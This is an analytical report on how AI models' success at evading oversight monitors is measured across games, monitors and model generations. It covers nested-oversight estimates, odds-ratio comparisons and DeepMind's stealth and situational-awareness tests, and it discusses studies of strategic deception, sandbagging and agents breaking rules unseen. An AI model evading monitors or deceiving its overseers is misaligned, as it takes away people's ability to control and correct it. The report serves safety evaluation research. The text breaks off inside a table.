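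The number of attempts allowed also affected the first factor. An evader had up to five attempts to produce a working fault in each program. If one model succeeds on 20% of attempts and another on 50%, and the attempts are independent, then with five attempts they have a 67% and a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The stronger model is 2.5 times as likely to succeed with one attempt but only 1.4 times as likely with five. A different limit could therefore have changed the slope of the evaders' line, even with the same models and overseers.

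### The nested-oversight estimates

The percentages in the table's last column come from a calculation, not from games. Nested oversight is a plan for supervising very capable systems in stages. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, and if that works, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The plan fails if any stage fails, so for n stages:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

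Each p is the overseer's chance of winning that stage, which Engels and colleagues read off the fitted lines. They divided the total gap in general ability into equal steps and chose the number of steps that gave the best result. Adding a step makes each stage easier to win but adds another chance to fail.

For example, suppose that both slopes are 1 and that an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an evader of the same general ability. If the final evader is 400 points higher in general ability than the first overseer, oversight in a single stage succeeds half the time. With two stages, the overseer wins each one 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three stages, oversight succeeds 56% of the time, so two stages are best. Without the 400-point advantage, one stage succeeds 9% of the time and two stages only 6%. The best chance of success across the same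 gap in general ability can therefore be 58% or 9%, depending on the rules of the game.

The 51.7% for Debate is the estimated chance that overseers would win every stage of the best chain when the final evader's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. It assumes that every model lies exactly on the fitted lines, that neither line levels off, and that one stage has no effect on the next. Engels and colleagues simulated only single stages. Their models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so a 400-point gap is wider than any between the models they tested. The estimated chances fall as the gap widens and, according to the online summary, are close to zero at around 1,000 points.

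None of the four numbers is the chance that people would keep control of a real AI system. The evaders had instructions to evade, so the numbers don't measure how inclined a model is to try. The high figure for Debate also depends on the flat line for debaters, which comes at least partly from having someone argue for the true answer.

### One scale within a game, several across games

The ratings look reasonably useful within each game. In Mafia, for instance, they rose fairly steadily with a measure of ability that did not involve Mafia, which would be surprising if the ratings were mostly noise. An evaluator who has chosen one game and a fixed set of overseers could plausibly use such a rating to compare evaders.

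A common scale is harder to defend across games. If two models are 200 points apart in general ability, then in a game where the evader's slope is 1, the abler model leads by 200 Elo points, and its odds of evading any given overseer are about 3.2 times the other's. In a game where the slope is 0, their odds are equal. As in the random-audit example, no additive scale can cover both results. This supports the part of the strong claim that concerns scales. It supports the part about rankings less, because a slope of 0 produces ties between models, not reversals.

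The four games differed in their tasks, their rules and the information the overseer had, as well as in their monitors, so they can't show how much of the difference in slopes came from the oversight. Some of it may have come from the tasks themselves, just as a student can be far ahead of a classmate in mathematics but level in French, whoever marks the exams.

Changing only the overseer within one game would give cleaner evidence. Engels and colleagues collected results of that kind, but their fit gives each model a single rating per role, which assumes that no overseer is unusually good at catching one particular evader. Any such effect is treated as error around the fitted value. Testing for it would require comparing the win rate in each pairing with the rate that the two ratings predict, and checking whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

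*An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* (2024), an earlier experiment, also tested every combination of deceiver and target. Models wrote misleading explanations for over 10,000 question-answer pairs, and the deception rate was the share of questions on which another model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Targets switched more often when they were weaker relative to the deceiver, but the weakest correlation the study reports, around −0.45, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The rest could be noise or could include effects of particular pairings, so relative ability alone predicted deception only roughly.

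The models are another limit. The strongest in the Engels study was a version of GPT-4o that is now several generations old. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive but did not train them to, which they say may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out that ratings from games among language models don't show how the models would fare against people.

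### Later experiments

Little work has directly followed up the study's central question. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews research on how safety problems change as models grow, and cites only Engels and colleagues on the relationship between oversight success and the capability gap. However, several experiments from 2026 test parts of the question with newer models.

The contest most similar to the Mafia game is a version of Werewolf in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), in which leading models from early 2026 played about 31,500 eight-player games. *Game Arena* estimates what each model contributes in each of four roles, because raw win rates mix a player's skill with the luck of being assigned an easier role. This is consistent with the decision to rate overseers and evaders separately. The paper's chess results also raise doubts about using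 one measure of general ability to predict play in a particular game. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 1,089 points below Gemini 3 Pro Preview, though both were among their developers' best models at the time.

Two studies of debate suggest that the capability gap is a poor predictor on the overseer's side too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had weaker models judge whether a stronger model's answer was correct, with or without a critic to challenge the answer. In two pairs of models tested on programming problems, the stronger model's solo success rate was about 9 percentage points above the judge's. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 14 points in one pair and by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points in the other. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked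 its objections instead of accepting them on trust. With only five pairings tested, Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis. Their debaters argued for positions they had chosen themselves, so the experiment measured how much a critic can help a judge rather than how well an evader can fool one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) varied the judge while keeping the debater the same. The capability gap between debater and judge was largest for humans and open-source models. Debate led the humans to correct their judgments but did not lead the weaker AI models to do so. Judges about equally far behind a debater can apparently respond to it quite differently.

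Engels and colleagues found that more capable overseers generally did better, but that may not hold for every monitoring task. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine models acting as monitors fell 30 to 49 points short of the best achievable result. The shortfall had no detectable link to the models' general ability, though nine models are too few to rule out a weak or moderate one. The instructions did make a difference, and the same models scored 99.7% and 100% once they were told what to compare.

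A monitor's quality may affect whether larger models look safer than smaller ones. Canale describes an experiment in which a lie detector monitored Llama 3 models. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with one billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. The trend was robust only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, so a laboratory with a weaker detector might not see the same improvement.

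## Why fixed benchmarks mislead across model generations

Engels and colleagues pitted all 14 of their models against one another within a single study, but developers and regulators usually want to know whether this year's model is better at evading oversight than last year's. Fixed benchmarks work fairly well for such comparisons in mathematics or programming, because their problems stay equally hard. The difficulty of an evasion test can change from year to year, because much of it comes from the monitor, and developers replace their monitors.

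### How ordinary benchmarks stay comparable

If one model solves 40% of a fixed set of problems and its successor solves 60%, the successor is better at those problems, provided that the answers were not in its training data. Once several models score close to 100%, however, the benchmark no longer shows which is better. Evaluators then move to a harder benchmark, but they cannot directly compare a 60% on the new one with a 95% on the old one.

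The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the current formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. This is the item response formula again, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. Epoch estimates C, D and α for all models and benchmarks together instead of setting difficulty by hand. A benchmark therefore counts as hard if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it.

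This is possible because some models took more than one test. Suppose a 2023 model and a 2024 model both took an easy benchmark, and the 2024 model and a 2025 model both took a hard one. The 2023 and 2025 models have no test in common, but they can be compared through the 2024 model.

Benchmarks with steeper slopes separate models more sharply. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A 10-point lead on the index therefore multiplies a model's odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Under Rasch's model, the multiple would be the same on both. Epoch's formula lets the multiples differ, but because every slope is positive, it still implies that all benchmarks rank the models in the same order, apart from noise.

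Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on the index in November 2026 with a score of 174, passing the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, matches Fable 5.2, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length before answering appeared. The rate among models without that training was 6 points a year.

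At these levels, some benchmarks have little left to measure. By the formula, a model at 169 should score 99.3% on ARC-AGI and a model at 174 should score 99.8%. WeirdML has a gentler slope, with expected scores of 87% and 91%, so it still distinguishes the two models a little. The index can keep rising because harder benchmarks are added, while the older ones keep new scores comparable with earlier ones.

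Scores on Epoch's index are meaningful only relative to each other, because Epoch chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A high score does not guarantee that a model can do any particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

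A model's score can also change when results for other models arrive, because Epoch fits all the data together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points below Bogaart and colleagues' November figure. A change in Epoch's statistical method that month moved the scores of stronger models by only about one point on average. These changes are small compared with the 24-point gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2.

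Rankings can also differ between subjects. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Fixed difficulty therefore does not guarantee a single ranking, but it does let anyone who doubts a comparison give both models the same questions again.

### Computing difficulty from the item itself

Joint estimation works only after some models have succeeded and others have failed, so it cannot give the difficulty of a question that no model has solved. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes computing difficulty from the question itself, before any leading model has attempted it.

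The questions are sequences to continue. One begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia, and the pattern is the countries of the Mediterranean, clockwise. To rate such a question, Hernández-Orallo uses a reference language model and looks for the cheapest description of the pattern that leads to the right continuation:

difficulty = min over p of (cost of p in bits + log₂ of the tokens needed)

Here p is a description in ordinary language, and it takes more bits when the reference model, after reading the sequence, assigns its wording a lower probability. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes. If the description with the fewest bits takes 30, and the reference model needs 1,024 tokens to work out the answer from it, the difficulty is 40 bits. Each further bit doubles the amount of searching a solver might have to do.

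In a trial with twelve models, performance fell as the computed difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' abilities on this test had an encouraging correlation of 0.76 with their scores on Epoch's index, but with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.9. The reference model had only 14 billion parameters, yet it could certify questions that were far too hard for the strongest model in the trial.

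Hernández-Orallo freezes the reference model, much as a tester might freeze a monitor. But the reference model only measures the question and doesn't compete with the model being tested, so testing a stronger model does not make the measurement worse. A frozen monitor does compete with the model being tested. The method also needs a fixed right answer. In an evasion test, the right answers are whatever outputs the monitor misses, so they change when the monitor does. Testers could conceivably compute a difficulty relative to one frozen monitor, but they couldn't use it to judge how hard the next monitor would be to evade.

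### Frozen monitors and updated ones

The simplest way to keep an evasion test constant is to fix the monitor, the threshold and the audit budget. Suppose each new generation has four times the previous generation's odds of evading the same monitor. Starting from 10%, the evasion rate then rises to 31%, 64%, 88%, 97% and 99%. The first few increases are easy to see, but the last would add only about five evasions in 200 attempts, a difference that chance could easily produce.

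By then the test would also have lost most of its practical interest, because no company would still be relying on that monitor. This could happen quickly if the monitor is built on a leading AI model. GPT-5 led Epoch's index in August 2025, and fifteen months later it was 24 points behind. *The Oversight Gap* found that general ability is a poor guide to skill at monitoring, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure how many more attacks a newer monitor would catch. But it makes it unlikely that a developer would keep using the old one.

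Testers could truthfully say they had frozen a monitor if they kept either its threshold or its false-positive rate the same, but the two choices can give different results. In one of the earlier signal detection examples, two models made identical attacks, but the second model's honest work looked slightly stranger to the monitor. If testers move from the first model to the second and keep the threshold at 2.33, the monitor flags 3.4% of honest outputs instead of 1%, more than three times what the auditors can review. If they keep the false-positive rate at 1%, they have to raise the threshold, and more attacks get through.

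The alternative is to test each model against the best monitor available at the time. This keeps the results relevant to actual deployments, but they no longer track capability across generations. In Epoch's formula with a slope of 1, an evasion rate of 10% means that the model's capability is 2.2 units below the monitor's difficulty. Raising both by five units leaves the expected rate at 10%. So if every model faces only the monitor of its own generation, we cannot tell from the results whether models and monitors have both improved enormously or neither has improved.

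### Four cells instead of two

Suppose that a developer tests an old model with an old monitor and reports an evasion rate of 10%. A year later it tests a new model with a new monitor and reports 11%. The full set of results, most of which the developer would not ordinarily collect, is:

| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's evasion rate | 10% | 3% |
| New model's evasion rate | 30% | 11% |
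| Old model's odds | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| New model's odds | 0.429 | 0.124 |
| Odds ratio | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The new model's odds of evading either monitor are about four times the old model's, but the published figure has moved by only one percentage point. The new monitor offsets nearly all of this increase because it cuts both models' odds to between a quarter and a third of what they were under the old monitor.

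The 11% is the relevant figure for a company that runs the new model behind the new monitor, and the old monitor's 30% might cause that company needless alarm. But the fourfold rise in the odds of evasion matters to anyone who has to plan for the monitor failing, or for another company running a similar model behind an older monitor. It also matters for the next generation, because if the odds rise fourfold again and the monitor does not improve, the evasion rate will go from 11% to 33%.

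Percentage points are a bad unit for measuring how much of the change came from the model and how much from the monitor, because the answer depends on which is changed first. If the developer had changed the model first, the new model would have raised the rate by 20 points and the new monitor would then have lowered it by 19. In the other order, the monitor would have lowered it by 7 points and the model would then have raised it by 8. Odds are a better unit because the new model multiplies them by nearly the same factor in either order (3.9 or 4.0).

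The developer cannot find this out from two cells, since the 10% and the 11% differ in both the model and the monitor. Testing the new model against the old monitor adds a third cell and gives the odds ratio of 3.9. But that ratio applies to a monitor the developer has just retired, and only testing the old model against the new monitor can show whether the advantage carries over. If the results are separable, the developer can use the other three cells to predict the missing one, which would be 3.1%. Relying on that prediction without running the test would mean assuming separability without checking it.

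A developer that can run only one extra test per generation should probably test the old model against the new monitor. The result gives an odds ratio under the current protocol and links the two generations, as a shared benchmark links models on Epoch's index. The developer can then stop using the old monitor.

Such links are imprecise unless the tests are large. With 200 attempts per cell, a rate of 3% means only six evasions, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 4 runs from 1.6 to 10. Chaining results over several generations compounds the error. After four links, the estimated rise in the odds would be 256-fold, with an interval from about 40 to 1,600. Running 2,000 attempts per cell would narrow the interval for a single link to between 3.0 and 5.4. Testing several older models against each new monitor would also help, because an unusual result for one model would affect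 the estimate less.

### When the four cells do not fit together

Suppose instead that the old model evades the new monitor 8% of the time, not 3%, and that the other three results are the same. The new model's odds of evasion are still 3.9 times the old model's under the old monitor, but only 1.4 times under the new one. How much better the new model is at evasion now depends on the monitor. Averaging the two ratios on a logarithmic scale gives 2.3, which is wrong for both monitors.

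The decomposition also starts to depend on which change comes first. If the model changes first, it multiplies the odds by 3.9 and the new monitor then divides them by 3.5. If the monitor changes first, it divides the odds by only 1.3 and the new model then multiplies them by 1.4. Both orders go from 10% to 11%, and the data give no reason to prefer one. The developer can still report the odds ratios from both orders, and the factor of 2.7 between them measures the interaction. With 200 attempts per cell, the 95% confidence interval for that factor would run from 1.1 to 6.5, so the developer could suspect an interaction but not say how large it is.

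A formula like Epoch's, with a different slope for each monitor, can account for an interaction like this one. On that reading, the new monitor separates the two models less sharply than the old one did. But with two models and two monitors, the formula will fit any four rates between 0 and 100% as long as the new model ranks higher under both monitors, so a good fit is not evidence that the formula is right. A third model provides the first check, because the slopes then have to predict a result they were not chosen to match.

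If the models' ranking reverses between monitors, no positive slope can make the comparison valid. For example, if the old model evaded the new monitor 15% of the time, the new model would be better at evading the old monitor but worse at evading the new one. This is plausible because a blue team often builds its next monitor from the latest model's successful attempts and may neglect the previous model's methods. The monitor would then be unusually strong against the new model in particular.

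Evaluators could go further and build an index like Epoch's, with monitors in place of benchmarks. Epoch's formula needs scores between 0 and 1, which evasion rates satisfy and Elo-style ratings do not, so Epoch leaves out benchmarks that report such ratings. Epoch also includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Under the same rule, an evasion index would need results for each model against at least four monitors that it evades between 10% and 90% of the time. This would take much more testing than reporting one figure per release, but no new statistics. The obstacle would be an interaction between models and monitors that reverses rankings, and evaluators would see it in the data.

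### Anthropic's documents as a series

Epoch's table of scores, compiled before its November change of method, includes a connected series for one developer's models. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scores 143. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scores 155, and Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scores 162. The 90% intervals for these three models do not overlap, so there is little doubt about their order.

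Readers cannot compare evasion rates across model generations without knowing how each model was monitored. Suppose that a later model matched Opus 4.6's 18% success rate at hiding a side task, but that the monitor could no longer read the model's reasoning. Losing that evidence should normally make evasion easier. The unchanged rate would then suggest that either the later model was worse at evasion or the monitor had improved, but a reader could not tell which from the rate alone. To compare the two models, Anthropic would have to test both with the same monitor, threshold and access to reasoning.

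Comparisons within a single document are more reliable. For its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic varied the instructions in one test and the number of attempts in another but kept the same model, so readers can attribute any difference in results to the testing procedure. Neither test shows how Mythos Preview compares with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic does compare generations on other abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes an example from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report on abilities and risks that Anthropic published with the model in November 2026. Teams of experts worked on biology problems with the model's help, and graders estimated how long it would have taken to reproduce their work without it. The estimate was 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison is fair if the teams were equally skilled and the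 graders applied the same standard both times. The graders could check whether their standard had shifted by marking the earlier submissions again.

Evasion testers can do something similar by having a new monitor score an old model's stored outputs. This takes little work and fills the missing cell even if the old model is no longer in service. But the old model tailored its attempts to the old monitor and might have made different ones against the new monitor, so the comparison probably exaggerates the new model's advantage. It is still better than having no link between the generations, if the testers report how they got the figure.

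Benchmark results should identify the model as exactly as they identify the monitor. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.2 has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it tested an early version of that model that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A single row for "version 5.2" in a table of evasion rates could therefore combine results from systems with different abilities or safeguards.

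Mowshowitz complains that the biology results keep rising and that nobody has said what number would be too high. For evasion rates, even a stated limit might not help. If a developer promised stronger safeguards once its latest model evaded its latest monitor 20% of the time, the move from 10% to 11% would not trigger the promise, even though the new model evades the old monitor 30% of the time. Limiting the current rate makes sense for limiting present risk, but the current rate doesn't show that the developer has become much more dependent on its monitor.

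### A review of the evidence on loss of control

Comparisons over time also depend on how well each study's results hold outside the laboratory. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, covered the whole of that property, and produced results that would generalise beyond the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

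The most widespread weakness was external validity, the ability to generalise. Of the 25 ratings (some studies covered more than one property), 24 were "proceed with caution", one was "insufficient" and none were "reasonable". Uuk and colleagues conclude that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence and does not mean a low probability. They note that the evidence is weak mostly because the test settings were artificial, not because studies looked for danger and found none. The judgments are also open to dispute, since more lenient ratings change the verdict on situational awareness from weakly implausible to weakly plausible.

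The review aims to assess capabilities "independent of potential guardrails", partly because how well guardrails work depends on a model's propensities. This works for a property such as persuasion. It would not work for evading a monitor, which is not on the review's list of eight, because evasion cannot be measured without a monitor. The review's five questions about external validity cover the choice of models and tasks, the realism of the setting, elicitation, the influence of the experimenters, and whether models recognise the test. A careful rater might ask about the monitor when judging realism, but none of the questions requires it.

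Weak external validity is a worse problem when a study does not describe its monitor, because readers then cannot tell even the direction of the error. When a setting is only artificial, they can often guess whether the real result would be higher or lower. In the four-cell example, a company that reads of a 30% evasion rate for the new model may face 11% because it has the better monitor, while a company with the weaker monitor may read of 11% and face 30%.

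It can also make results seem to disagree when they don't. Under the review's rules, a property counts as "speculative" when weak evidence for it and weak evidence against it are roughly balanced. Autonomous replication got that rating because one study found evidence for it and another found evidence against it. If two teams tested the same model for evasion, one with the old monitor and one with the new, a reviewer might well count 30% as evidence for the ability and 11% as evidence against it. Both measurements would be correct, and a sentence about the monitor in each paper would have resolved the conflict.

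Uuk and colleagues considered systems released up to mid-2025, and they warn that assessments may lag behind the most capable models. For an ordinary ability, this lag mainly undermines negative findings, since a later model may do what an earlier one could not, while a positive finding is usually still a fair guide to later models. A positive finding about evasion can also go out of date, because a better monitor may have removed the opportunity. Uuk and colleagues recommend using their ratings as a baseline for tracking later systems. An evasion study can serve as a baseline only if it identifies the monitor and the testers have kept a working copy of it. Otherwise, nobody can test the next model under the same conditions.

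## Measuring the component skills without a monitor

An evaluator without a working copy of last year's monitor cannot repeat last year's evasion test, but could still repeat a test that measured the skills evasion requires without a monitor. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, tests for two of these skills: stealth, the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. A model that lacks a skill every successful evasion needs should fail against any serious oversight, and evaluators could conclude this without agreeing on a protocol.

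### A ceiling for many protocols

Suppose that a model cannot reach a forbidden goal without first finding out what it has permission to do, and that it manages this in at most 5% of attempts. P(act) is then at most 0.05, so:

S(model, protocol) ≤ 0.05 × P(missed, given the act) ≤ 0.05

The evasion rate is at most 1.25% if the monitor misses a quarter of forbidden acts, 3.75% if it misses three-quarters, and 5% if there is no monitor. An evasion rate measured under one monitor does not set an upper limit on the rate under another.

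A skill score sets only a ceiling on the evasion rate. A model that always completes the first step may still never evade a good monitor, so a high score does not imply a high evasion rate. Low ceilings for two models also do not show which is better at evasion. But a company deciding whether to deploy a model may not need a ranking if it can show that the model is incapable of evasion.

The 5% also applies to a single attempt. Over 50 independent attempts, the model would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, so the defence's response to early failures still matters. Testers also have to establish the ceiling from a limited sample. A model that fails all 50 attempts at a test could still have a true success rate of nearly 6%, at 95% confidence.

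A more basic difficulty is that a skill may be necessary under one protocol but not another. For example, if the model's instructions list its permissions, it does not have to discover them, and the 5% ceiling no longer applies. The ceiling covers every protocol under which the step is necessary, which could be many but is not all of them.

### DeepMind's sixteen tests

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) present five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. They argue that a model that does not succeed on these tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's intentions).

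In one awareness test, a configuration file limits the length of the model's outputs, but the task requires longer ones. The model succeeds only if it notices the limit and changes it. The test has no opponent that responds to the model, so its difficulty is fixed, much like that of a mathematics question.

DeepMind's stealth tests depend more on oversight than its awareness tests do, so they are further from measuring the model alone. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent who can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. The model's score depends on how often that system checks and what it notices, so this amounts to a small evasion test with a fixed monitor.

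According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges that DeepMind counted. DeepMind also looked for sandbagging and found transcripts in which the model recognised that its environment was artificial, but none in which it deliberately underperformed.

These low scores affected how DeepMind interpreted a finding by outside testers that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter deceptive behaviour, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Such an argument from inability can be useful because it does not require the developer to show that a model has good intentions.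 But if the argument is wrong, the developer may dismiss a warning that it should have acted on.

### The levels in DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. Version 2.0, published in February 2025, introduced two levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first when it has enough stealth and situational awareness that, without added safeguards, DeepMind cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The proposed safeguard was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second level when DeepMind cannot rule out the same outcome even with monitoring.

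DeepMind linked the levels to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptably low. A developer could argue that a model is below the first level and so cannot substantially undermine control. Failing that, it could argue that tests show its automated monitoring is good enough to catch the model. Once neither argument works, the model has reached the second level. That level therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. The same model could drop back below it if the monitor improved, or rise above it if the monitor could no longer follow the model's reasoning. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind said it did not expect automated monitoring to remain sufficient if models became much stronger at instrumental reasoning.

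Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, described the misalignment levels as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting risk at those levels. Version 3.1, from April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026), gave them a firmer role. It introduced "tracked capability levels", which an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner.

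One of these is the Stealth and Situational Awareness level. Section 3.2.1 defines situational awareness as the "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting" and stealth as the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". A model reaches the level when its instrumental reasoning gives it enough of both that, "absent additional mitigations, we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The wording is almost the same as that of the first level in version 2.0. The second level in version 2.0 has no direct successor, because the more serious levels for misalignment now depend on how far a model can speed up or automate AI research.

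When a model reaches the tracked level, DeepMind periodically assesses the remaining misalignment risk. These assessments may consider the model's inclinations, its capabilities and the company's defences. They also cover high-risk uses inside Google, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, DeepMind adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It requires a full safety case only at the higher, "critical" levels.

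DeepMind treats a model below every level as an acceptable risk because it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. If a model does poorly on the component tests, DeepMind may therefore not carry out the assessment that would examine its defences. This makes the phrase "basic oversight mechanisms" important, but the framework's glossary does not define it. The current level mentions a monitor less openly than the old second level did, but its definition of stealth still assumes one. Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had reached the level, because they had different oversight in mind.

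### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most detailed outside examination of this approach is by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A team of six spent about four person-months on DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. As they state it, the argument runs:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
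2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have top human-level stealth, or does not have enough situational awareness.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm in its deployment, even if it were misaligned.

"Top human-level" means the 95th percentile of human ability. The argument holds if its premises are true, because lacking either skill would be enough. Barrett and colleagues credit the approach with avoiding the harder problem of proving that a model is aligned, and call DeepMind's case unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses.

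The high bar for stealth comes from an analogy with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be about as skilled as those people. The bar is the stealth needed to beat one particular protocol, the company's default oversight of its staff, and it would be lower if the oversight were weaker.

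In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind cites threat modelling and examples as support for the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. The analogy holds only if ordinary oversight has worked well in the past, companies watch AI systems at least as closely as they watch people, and AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind itself had noted reasons to doubt this: a model can act faster than people can review its work, may have more opportunities to cause harm, and may face weaker oversight because close review is expensive.

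### Severe harm from a single change

Barrett and colleagues also looked for cases of severe harm under ordinary oversight. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the harm came from a single accepted change that took no exceptional skill at concealment.

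The CrowdStrike case is a better counterexample than the Knight Capital case. DeepMind's paper does not define severe harm, so Barrett and colleagues used their own definition, which includes losses of more than $1 billion from one incident. Knight Capital lost less than half that amount.

Both incidents were also accidents, so while they refute the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, they don't show how often a deliberate attempt by an unskilled saboteur would succeed. Companies accept enormous numbers of changes, and very few cause a disaster. A model with no talent for concealment might have to try many times, and defenders might well catch it early. That is a reasonable argument for DeepMind's conclusion as a statement about probability. But it holds only if someone checks the changes and acts on what they find, so it also relies on a protocol.

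The safety case's second gap is that DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, but people use it with software that supplies information, stores memories and provides tools. According to Barrett and colleagues, this software can provide part of both skills, so the model itself may need less stealth and awareness than the safety case assumes. They recommend testing the system as deployed or limiting the claim to what DeepMind tested.

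To address the uncertainty about oversight, they similarly propose that DeepMind limit the claim to a specific environment with specific oversight mechanisms, and that nobody apply the safety case where those mechanisms are missing. This would make the argument more defensible but less independent of the protocol. On first reading, some of the reviewers were already unsure whether it was an inability argument (that the model could not cause the harm) or a control argument (that the safeguards would stop it). If assessing the inability claim requires specifying the oversight first, then the weak claim about evasion rates applies to inability as well.

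The review holds DeepMind to a demanding standard, because Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case as support for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as exploratory research. Missing details about oversight matter less in a paper that demonstrates a method than under version 3.1, which appeared ten days before the review and allows a model below every level to go ahead.

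### What the test results support

Even if everyone agreed on the pass mark, the tests would still have to show that a model was below it. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the eleven awareness tests check essentially the same thing, whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to complete its task, so they count only about three distinct tests. A model could also fail because it gives up too soon or uses its tools badly, even if it understands its situation. Most of the tests take place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over weeks of use.

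Only two of the five stealth tests gave the reviewers much evidence of inability. A third requires long-term planning, so a model that plans poorly would fail it even if the model were stealthy. In a fourth, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which is weak evidence of ability. The human results that DeepMind used for comparison came from few people and varied widely.

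Barrett and colleagues conclude that the results moderately support the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on these tasks and that current models do not reliably show the kind of awareness the tests measure. The results only weakly support the broader claims that the model lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in deployment. The sixteen tests overlap, so they are not sixteen independent reasons for confidence. The reviewers give no probabilities because of this overlap and because any numbers would be highly subjective.

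### Distance from the pass mark

A mistake about oversight matters much less for a model that is far below the pass mark. Suppose that the item response formula from earlier gives a model's chance of evading oversight, with a sharpness of 1 and with the oversight setting the difficulty. One model's ability is five units below the difficulty that the safety case assumes, and another's is one unit below. The actual oversight then turns out to be two units weaker:

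| | Oversight as assumed | Weaker oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Model five units below | 0.7% | 4.7% |
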